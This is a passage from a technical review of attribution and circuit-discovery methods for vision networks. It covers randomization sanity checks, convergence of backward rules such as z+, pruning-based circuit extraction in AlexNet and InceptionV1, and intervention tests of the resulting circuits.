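Khakzar and colleagues found the same effect when summing over channels within one hidden layer. Grad-CAM weights each channel's activations by its average gradient, then sums over the channels. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, its maps for the two classes had a correlation of 0.03. Taking absolute values before the sum raised the correlation to 0.69. In earlier blocks, the correlation with absolute values was at least 0.94. The total at each position therefore needs to keep the signs of the contributions, even when the backward rule is sound.

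### Jumps of two or three layers

Most of these experiments backpropagate through a whole network, often including dense layers, where convergence is fastest. Attribution from mixed3b to conv2d2 passes through only a few convolutions, so applying the results to it is partly inference.

Between adjacent layers, the maps do not converge, because the z+ rule uses the later unit's own weights. Over longer distances, convergence depends on kernel size. Sixt and colleagues point out that a 1×1 convolution does not mix positions, so the maps can converge only among the channels at one position. With overlapping kernels, the maps also converge across positions, but more slowly than with dense layers. The last block of ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7×7 positions, so a few successive 3×3 kernels cover most of it.

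Two mixed3b units that are far apart will keep different attribution maps because they have different receptive fields. Maps for two channels at the same position are more likely to become similar, and may rank the same conv2d2 channels highest.

For a rough estimate of how soon this could happen, suppose that weights are random with a mean of zero, all units are equally active, and each layer in between has 32 channels, like the bottleneck in mixed3b's 5×5 branch. Ignoring positions, the z+ maps for two channels would have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 one layer back, 0.88 two layers back and 0.99 three layers back. Convergence should be slower in a trained network, because its weights are more selective and its activity is uneven, but two or three layers may still be enough to blur the difference between units.

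CSC can start at any layer, so it could be run from mixed3b to conv2d2 to measure whether the rule still depends on the unit explained. A simpler check is to run the rule from several unrelated channels at one position and compare the resulting maps, with the ordinary gradient as a reference.

Combining rules helps only partly. A common combination uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that with this combination, VGG-16's maps changed under randomization, but mainly by becoming stronger or weaker in different regions. On ResNet-50, they still found global convergence.

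Another approach is to compare classes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the class labels compete, after which input times gradient and LRP change much more under randomization. For hidden units, the equivalent would be to compare a unit's map with those of other channels at the same position. But this comparison would reveal little if the rule has already made the maps almost parallel.

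### Why expanded weights pass

Expanded weights don't have this convergence problem in the randomization test. Changing the later weights V in the product V · W by an amount D changes the result by D · W, which is zero only if the changes happen to cancel. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of any linear model passes the test because it consists of the model's weights. Expanded weights also involve no image whose outline could survive randomization.

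Passing a randomization test shows that the result depends on the weights, but not that it describes the real network. In the boundary detector ReLU(h − l) + ReLU(l − h), replacing the two outgoing weights of 1 with random values of 0.7 and −0.4 raises h's expanded weight from 0 to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The test requires such a change, even though the original 0 hid a strong connection. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient.

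### Objections to the test

Random noise would pass as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score when the test uses SSIM. One factor of SSIM is

(2·cov(A, B) + k) / (var(A) + var(B) + k)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and k is a small constant. For independent noise the covariance is zero, so the whole factor is close to zero. A noisy method can therefore seem more sensitive to the weights than a clean one, and ordinary gradients are noisy.

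Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. Skip connections also carry signals past a randomized layer, and in ResNet-34 the class scores before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated.

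Strong activations also tend to remain influential. For example, two groups might have the same number of units, all with random weights, with every activation in one group at least five times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 6%.

The two kinds of test can give sharply conflicting results. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked image patches with blurred ones and found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect on the class score much better than gradient methods did, despite doing worse under randomization. They conclude that the randomization test can show whether a method's attributions respond to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods whose attributions do.

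This is a strong argument against using the test to rank methods. It is weaker against the other evidence for convergence, because comparing random classes and measuring CSC both leave the trained network unchanged. Zheng and colleagues also tested the role of strong activations in VGG-16 by starting the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of the active units in a layer. Both gave the same map when the pass started from the higher layers, so strong activations cannot be the whole explanation.

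A backward rule can also succeed with blurred patches and still converge. A map of whatever the network responds to will include many pixels that matter for the top class, even if the map would be the same for another class. Such a map may be good enough to explain a class score, but attribution between hidden layers has to distinguish a unit from its neighbours.

Other replies concern how researchers ran the test. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that integrated gradients had appeared insensitive to randomization because the comparison ignored signs and included pixels whose attribution the choice of baseline had set to zero. When they corrected both problems, the maps for trained and random networks were uncorrelated. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradient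 unmodified respond to randomization.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because its maps highlighted the relevant object in the trained network but not in the random one. This fits Nie and colleagues' account if the trained early layers had learned to filter out the irrelevant objects. *CASE* (2025), which tests statistically whether maps differ between classes, found that they did for DenseNet-201 in five training runs. It also found that the layer closest to the classifier was not always the best to use, because nearly all its channels were active at once.

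Tests from 2026 show that the choice of measure still matters. *Playing the Network Backward* dropped SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and used HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values, which cannot detect a change of sign. *Hidden Monotonicity* randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a relevance method that writes the network as a difference of two convex functions. Only SSIM changed, falling to about 0.5.

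*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict in a vision transformer for medical images. After full randomization, the model's built-in attribution map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the rank correlation had turned negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their highest values are in different places. The z+ rule's similarity of 0.999999 is too close to 1 to be explained this way. But values near 0.9 are plausible over a jump of two or three layers, so a comparison of two units' maps over that distance should also include their rankings.

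## Testing attributions by removing and rebuilding connections

Changing the network itself is a stronger test of an attribution than randomization, because it checks the attribution against what the network does. Randomization tests only compare one attribution with another. If an attribution correctly identifies the connections that build a unit, keeping only those connections should preserve the unit's activations, and removing them should destroy the activations.

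Both parts of the test are necessary. Suppose a late unit computes f = h1 + h2, and h1 and h2 are equal on every image. An attribution that includes only h1 passes the first part, because h1 alone rises and falls exactly as f does. But removing h1 leaves half of f, which shows that the attribution is incomplete. An attribution that includes the whole network would pass both parts, so the set of connections also has to be small.

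### Scoring every kernel behind a channel

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, applied the first part of the test to everything between the image and a hidden channel. They looked for a set of at most κ kernels that minimizes

Σ |f(x) − f′(x)|, summed over a set of images x

where f is the channel's response in the full network and f′ is its response when only those kernels remain. Each kernel either keeps its trained weights or becomes zero. Hamblin and colleagues ruled out retraining because they wanted circuits that the network already contained. There are far too many combinations of kernels to try, so they gave each kernel a score and kept the kernels with the highest scores.

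The three scores come from research on making networks smaller, with f replacing the training error in each formula. ActGrad is a version of activation times gradient. Each kernel produces its own map, which the network adds to the maps of the other kernels in the same output channel. ActGrad multiplies each value in the kernel's map by the gradient of f with respect to that value, then averages the absolute values. SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights and their gradients. FORCE runs SNIP ten times, removing more kernels each time, because a kernel's importance can change once others are gone.

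ActGrad and SNIP both sum the products g(p) · w(d) · x(p + d), where g(p) is the gradient at position p of the kernel's map, w(d) is the weight at offset d, and x(p + d) is the input at position p + d. Before taking absolute values, ActGrad sums over offsets, so opposite effects within one position can cancel, while SNIP sums over positions, so opposite effects in different parts of the image can cancel.

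All three scores are absolute values computed for one image, and Hamblin and colleagues then summed them over images. A kernel that excites the target on some images and inhibits it on others therefore still gets a high score. This avoids the cancellation that gave the boundary detector an expanded weight of zero.

The comparison covered AlexNet, VGG11, InceptionV1, ResNet18 and a second AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. In each network, Hamblin and colleagues chose 60 channels at random from the third convolutional layer onwards. They computed the scores on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, and pruned each channel's circuit to 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels connected to the channel. They measured the correlation between each channel's original activations and its activations after pruning.

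The three gradient scores performed about equally well, though ActGrad did slightly better at some sizes. All three did better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights, even in the AlexNet trained to have few large kernels. The tests also included random pruning as a baseline.

A small example shows why weight size is a poor guide:

```
x1 --(10)--> m1 --(0.01)--> f      product 0.1
x2 --( 1)--> m2 --( 2  )--> f      product 2
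```

Ranking connections by size keeps the one from x1 to m1 first, although that connection hardly affects f. A gradient from f is multiplied by the weight of 0.01, so it gives this connection a low score. Expanded weights would also get this case right, because they multiply the weights along each path. The size baseline can therefore fail without this being evidence against expanded weights.

### Thirteen kernels out of 12,864

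Channels differ greatly in how many kernels they need. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version trained with the penalty, every channel kept a correlation above 0.99 when only half of its kernels remained. At 20% and below, the correlations varied more between channels, but a few channels were still well preserved with only 0.1% of their kernels.

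Extreme pruning often fails because it leaves no complete path from the image to the target. This happened in 5.7% of circuits with 1% of the kernels left, 29.8% with 0.5% left, and 80.7% with 0.1% left. Hamblin and colleagues counted circuits without a complete path as having a correlation of zero.

One success is channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. In the full network, 12,864 kernels lead to it, but 13 of them were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals, so the whole computation fits in one diagram. The thickest connections indicate that the channel mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its receptive field. The feature visualization from the full network looks much more complicated. Hamblin and colleagues generated the diagram's visualizations from the pruned circuit so that they match the computation shown.

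The diagram explains the channel's response to 2,000 ordinary photographs. The other 12,851 kernels may still matter for details that rarely affect the correlation, such as how the channel responds to unusual colours.

### Separate circuits for terriers and metal

A unit that responds to two seemingly unrelated things might detect something they share that people overlook, or it might combine two separate computations. Pruning can distinguish these explanations. If the unit performs one shared computation, the kernels needed for one kind of image should also be enough for the other.

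Hamblin and colleagues looked for channels whose 300 strongest activations fell into clusters. Channel 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the penalized AlexNet responded strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They scored the kernels once on the terrier images and once on the metal images, then pruned the two circuits to 70 sizes, from 50% to 0.5% of the kernels. At each size they measured how far the activations had moved from their original values, relative to the original mean.

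The terrier circuit still responded normally to terriers at sizes where it had lost its response to metal, and the metal circuit did the reverse. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where the filters detect edges and simple spots, but diverged in later layers. A channel that responds to monkey faces and written text gave a similar result.

Any two sets of images might produce different circuits because each circuit is fitted to its own images. To check this, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and metal images, split them at random into two halves and repeated the procedure. The resulting circuits shared most of their kernels in every layer, and each worked as well on the other half as on the half it was fitted to. The earlier separation therefore came from the difference between terriers and metal.

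Even a channel with a single clear meaning can have separable parts. Channel 53 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer appears to detect concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, then pruned the network to a circuit for one arc that strongly excited the channel. The circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. A circuit for a different orientation shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners inhibited the channel, and circuits for corners at different angles were also largely separate. The channel seems to combine evidence for arcs at each orientation with evidence against corners.

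### A perfect correlation with the wrong values

Correlation ignores any constant added to the activations and any positive factor that multiplies them. Hamblin and colleagues used its absolute value, so even a circuit that reversed the sign of every activation would score 1. In this made-up example, the pruned circuit halves each activation and adds 5:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
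|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pruned circuit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Pruned circuit minus 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The correlation between the first two rows is exactly 1. But if the next layer computes ReLU(f − 3), it gets 0, 0, 1 and 7 from the full network and 2, 3, 4 and 7 from the pruned circuit. Hamblin and colleagues point out that the original activations are easy to recover from the circuit's, which is good enough for finding what a channel responds to, but the network's later layers don't recover them. The absolute differences used for the terrier and metal circuits would have revealed the problem.

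Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, prune AlexNet to find circuits for its 1,000 output units, one for each category. To test a circuit, they replace the original unit's output with the circuit's and leave the other 999 units unchanged. They measure how often the network correctly predicts the category, minus how often it predicts the category when it is absent. Because pruning can shift the output as a whole, they also fit a single bias that is added to the pruned unit.

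In the example, the best bias might be −5, which gives the last row of the table. This removes the shift, but one bias cannot correct the scale, so the activations are still half their proper size and ReLU(f − 3) now gives 0, 0, 0 and 2. In Andrade and Konkle's test, however, a serious scale error would lower the score, because the pruned unit competes with units that still have their original scale.

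On new images, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the full network. They contained roughly half of the network's weights, which makes them much larger than the 13-kernel circuit. This may be because the test is stricter, though recognizing a category is also harder than finding a magenta dot. Most pairs of categories used very similar circuits, but some overlapped little. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a related conference abstract, gives a range from under 1% to over 99% shared connections.

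### Curve detectors built by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote new weights themselves, whereas pruning can only keep or discard weights that training produced. They had studied how InceptionV1 builds the ten curve detectors in mixed3b from simple edge filters, which combine into short line segments, then into lines and small curves, and finally into larger curves. At each step, a detector has positive weights to the simpler detectors that match its outline, and the same design recurs at many angles.

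To test this account, the researchers set the weights of an empty network according to these rules, without copying the trained values. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, about 50,000 parameters in total. Cammarata and colleagues showed artificial curves to both networks, and the hand-built detectors responded much like the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations.

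This is strong evidence that the rules are sufficient to detect curves. A network missing a necessary step would probably fail, whereas readers might not notice the same gap in a written explanation. The experiment also gives some support to expanded weights over a short distance, because Olah and colleagues found the arcs of positive weight by multiplying through a bottleneck, and a network built on that pattern works.

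The two networks can agree on artificial curves and still work differently, because different weights can produce similar responses. They may also disagree on photographs. The hand-built network is less robust to changes in colour and texture, while Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that the natural detectors largely ignore such changes.

The artificial curves are also unusual images. Some activated the natural detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. The most closely studied detector was active on only 11% of ordinary images. A complete reconstruction would have to match its many weak responses, including partial responses to angles and a slight preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. It would also have to reproduce the detectors' flaws, since barely visible changes to a curve can shift their activations by several standard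 deviations.

Olah also describes an experiment in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made InceptionV1 misclassify animals facing right. This fits the earlier account of separate detectors for each direction, which the network later combines.

### Cutting the connections between two layers

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, automated the search for such circuits with a method called cross-layer attribution. For an earlier channel m and a later channel n, the score on one image is

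score(m, n) = |a_m| · ∂‖z_n‖ / ∂a_m

where a_m is the activation of m and ‖z_n‖ is the overall size of n's map (the square root of the sum of its squared values). In InceptionV1, the layers are whole modules such as mixed4b and mixed4c, so the gradient also passes through the bottlenecks inside a module.

Rajaram and colleagues average the scores over a few images of a concept, then choose k channels per layer. In the first layer, they start with the channels that have the largest total score towards the next layer. In each later layer, they choose the channels that receive the most from those already selected. They then go back and forth through the layers, replacing channels until the selection stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, the method found all four units of a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand, plus several other units that respond to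 cars.

The scores keep their signs when averaged, so positive and negative scores can partly cancel. In the earlier boundary detector, h was 0.8 with a slope of +1 on one image and 0.2 with a slope of −1 on the other. Applying the formula across both steps at once gives an average of (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, while ActGrad's absolute values would give an average of 0.5.

To test the circuits, Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish, in which each image combines two objects, such as a tabby cat and pajamas. It has 20 classes made from ten kinds of object. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on these classes and looked for circuits for single objects in the last three layers. They then blocked only the connections between the circuit's first two layers:

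1. Run the image and save the activations in both layers.
2. Set the circuit's channels in the earlier layer to zero and run the network again.
3. In the later layer, restore the saved activations of every channel outside the circuit.
4. Continue to the output.

Silencing a channel normally affects everything after it. Step 3 matters for attribution between layers because it lets the change spread only through the circuit's own channels in the later layer.

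Cutting the tabby circuit should make the network worse at classes with a tabby without affecting the others. Cutting the channels chosen by cross-layer attribution had by far the largest effect on classes with the object. Cutting the most active channels had a smaller but clear effect, and cutting random channels had almost none. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, because the network stopped wrongly choosing classes with the object whose circuit was cut. When the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it spread its prediction roughly evenly over all the classes with a loafer.

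Circuits made of the channels with the largest weights also had almost no effect. This baseline is closer to how people have studied weights by hand, but it uses only the size of direct connections. It leaves out what the images activate and the products of weights along longer paths.

### Measuring influence by silencing

*Granular Concept Circuits* measures influence by silencing channels instead of taking gradients. It keeps only the decreases this causes in the next layer, turns them into shares of the total, and selects the exceptionally large ones. To be connected, two channels must also have more top-activating images in common than average. This removes links between channels that influence each other but seem to represent different things.

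The search starts from channels that are among the top 1% in activation for a given image and follows strong connections forwards, so one image can produce many circuits. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17, including ones for sky, flags and clocks. To test them, the researchers silenced all the channels in an image's circuits and measured the class score before the network converts it to a probability. The averages for 100 images were:

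| Channels silenced | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| The circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Same number, at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Same number, outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly matter, but comparing them with random channels favours them. They start from channels that are unusually active on the image, so silencing them removes more activity. Rajaram and colleagues' comparison with the most active channels is a stricter test.

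The researchers also removed and restored single connections in the last block of ResNet-50, from the strongest to the weakest. The output changed slightly faster when they ranked connections by cross-layer attribution than when they used their own scores, which come from silencing one channel at a time. So silencing is not automatically a better measure of influence than a gradient, even when the test itself removes connections. One reason may be that silencing channels one at a time misses what happens when several disappear together.

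### Circuits that survive a change of images

All these methods depend on the images used to find the circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, measure this dependence and set a limit on it. They take any method that selects channels from a set of images and run it on 1,000 random subsets. Each subset omits each image with probability p. A channel enters the final circuit only if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs. The guarantee then covers changes to as many as

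r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

images, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose r images change. With probability p^r, the random subset omits all of them, and the change makes no difference. The share of runs that select a channel can therefore move by at most 1 − p^r. A channel that started above τ stays above one half if

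τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ ½

Solving for r gives the formula. The usual settings for vision are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One changed image can lower the share by at most 0.4, from 95% to 55%, but two could lower it by 0.64, so the guarantee covers only one changed image. It also ensures only a majority, since a channel that fell to 55% would miss the 95% threshold if someone repeated the whole procedure. Larger image sets allow higher values of p, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes.

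The test silenced every channel outside the circuit, using 100 ImageNet classes. With the best circuit size for each method, ResNet-101 recognized 95% of the images when reduced to certified circuits and 83% when reduced to ordinary ones. The certified circuits contained 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. The channels left out of the certified circuits often responded to things that merely accompany the object, such as hands and wrists in photographs of digital watches.

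These accuracies come from testing each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would be right every time. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network recognized 7% of the images and the certified circuits recognized 94%, so the circuits do not reproduce the full network's behaviour. Deducting for false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle do, would show how much of the improvement comes from a bias towards the class.

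A circuit can also be stable without being correct. A backward rule that highlights the same channels regardless of the target being explained, as the converging rules do, would produce very stable circuits.

### A gain from corrected gradients, in another architecture

The clearest measurement of what a modified gradient adds comes from vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and used gradients to find connections between the resulting features. It then repeated the search with LibraGrad, which removes some backward paths and rescales others to reduce noise. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference between the two searches shows the effect of modifying the gradient.

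The study used 1,500 ImageNet images and two main measures. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that the circuit preserves when all other features are set to their median activation. Causality is the average proportion by which features later in the circuit weaken when the researchers remove the circuit's features in an earlier layer. Both are averages over circuits of different sizes, in percent:

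| Model | Faithfulness, ordinary gradient | Faithfulness, corrected | Causality, ordinary gradient | Causality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 74.2 | 94.1 | 48.6 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | 64.1 | 85.1 | 43.4 | 54.8 |
| CLIP | 52.2 | 82.3 | 43.0 | 53.8 |

The causality score is more relevant here because it measures influence between hidden layers, including non-adjacent ones. Its gain is smaller, between 6 and 11 percentage points, and random features already scored 31% to 36%. When single neurons replaced autoencoder features, the gain in faithfulness ranged from 2 points in CLIP to 35 in ViT.

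These results show that changing the backward rule can greatly improve attribution between layers, but not which rule to use in InceptionV1. Vision transformers combine information through attention, and their gradients are noisy for reasons that may not apply to a network of rectifiers and max pooling.

### Unusual activations

Setting thousands of kernels to zero at once can produce combinations of activations that no image would, even though zero is a normal value for a unit after a rectifier. Suppose a unit receives excitation of 6, inhibition of −5 and a bias of −2. Its sum is −1, so it is off. If pruning removes the inhibition, the sum becomes 4 and the unit turns on, even though the image contains no new evidence for its feature. Later layers then receive a signal they would not normally get. The curve detector described above has an average sum of about −200 before its rectifier,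 so removing inhibition could easily make it respond in the wrong places.

If pruning removes every kernel leading to a middle channel, the channel can still send its bias forwards. Hamblin and colleagues removed these leftover biases from the circuits in their diagrams. Removing them changed the correlations only when less than 10% of the kernels remained, and usually not by much.

Zero can also be a misleading reference. Zeroing a channel that computes 10 − x, as in the earlier example, affects the next layer the same way as setting x to 10. Replacing the channel with its median activation would avoid this.

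*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) uses a more specific replacement when testing vision transformers. It cuts the object out of a photograph, fills in the background with another model, and runs the network on the result. The activations from this edited image then replace those on every connection outside the circuit. They come from a plausible image, although mixing them with activations from the original can still create combinations that neither image produced. This test measures how much a connection matters to recognizing the object, while zeroing removes everything the connection carries, including information about the background, so the results of the two tests are not interchangeable.

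### Several circuits for one unit

More than one circuit can pass the test. In the example f = h1 + h2, keeping either input gives a perfect correlation. If the unit instead computed the larger of the two, removing either one would have no effect, so both would look unimportant in a test that removes one connection at a time. The test would have to remove both together to show that they matter.

Real networks show similar ambiguity. Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the ActGrad scores within each layer before pruning. For 20 channels of the penalized AlexNet, with 10% of the kernels left, the original method kept almost all the first-layer kernels, while the rescaled version kept about 35% to 60%. Rescaling improved the correlation for some channels and worsened it for others, so the comparison didn't establish which kernels were the right ones to keep. *Granular Concept Circuits* found that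 a looser threshold, which admits more connections, did not make the class score fall further. The researchers suspect the additional channels were redundant.

It is therefore safer to call a circuit sufficient for a unit's behaviour on certain images than to call it the unit's circuit. Running several methods and looking for the kernels they all keep would give a better idea of which kernels are necessary.

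### The choice of images

The terrier and metal circuits clearly depend on the images used. Hamblin and colleagues used this dependence deliberately, but it can also go unnoticed. If most of the images used for unit 345, the boundary detector, have fine texture on the left, pruning could discard the kernels needed when it is on the right and still achieve a high correlation on similar images.

Using more images helps only if they include the missing case. Andrade and Konkle found that four images per category were enough for a stable ranking of weights, but the ranking may be stable even when every set of images omits the same case. The guarantees in *Certified Circuits* have this limit too. If every photograph of a crocodile shows a river bank, so does every random subset, and the method may certify channels that respond to river banks. It is more informative to test a circuit on images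 chosen to differ in one respect, as Hamblin and colleagues did with arcs and corners, than on another random sample.

### Expanded weights and interventions

No published study appears to have directly compared expanded weights with the effects of interventions in a convolutional network. The pruning experiments used gradients from real images, and their weight-based baselines used the sizes of single kernels or direct connections. The CODEC experiments removed channels according to their contributions to class scores. The hand-built curve detectors come closest to such a test, but they support a general pattern of weights and do not show whether a larger expanded weight means a stronger effect.

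Such a test would not be difficult. For a unit in mixed3b, one could rank the channels of conv2d2 by expanded weight, by the total strength of all paths regardless of sign, and by average contribution over many images. One could then silence the top channels in each ranking, with random channels and equally active channels for comparison, to see which ranking best predicts the change in the unit. Unit 345 and channel 89 of conv2d2 would be a good test case because the paths between them nearly cancel. If silencing the channel changes the unit on images with fine texture on one side of a vertical line, the size of that change would show how much influence the near-zero expanded weights hide.
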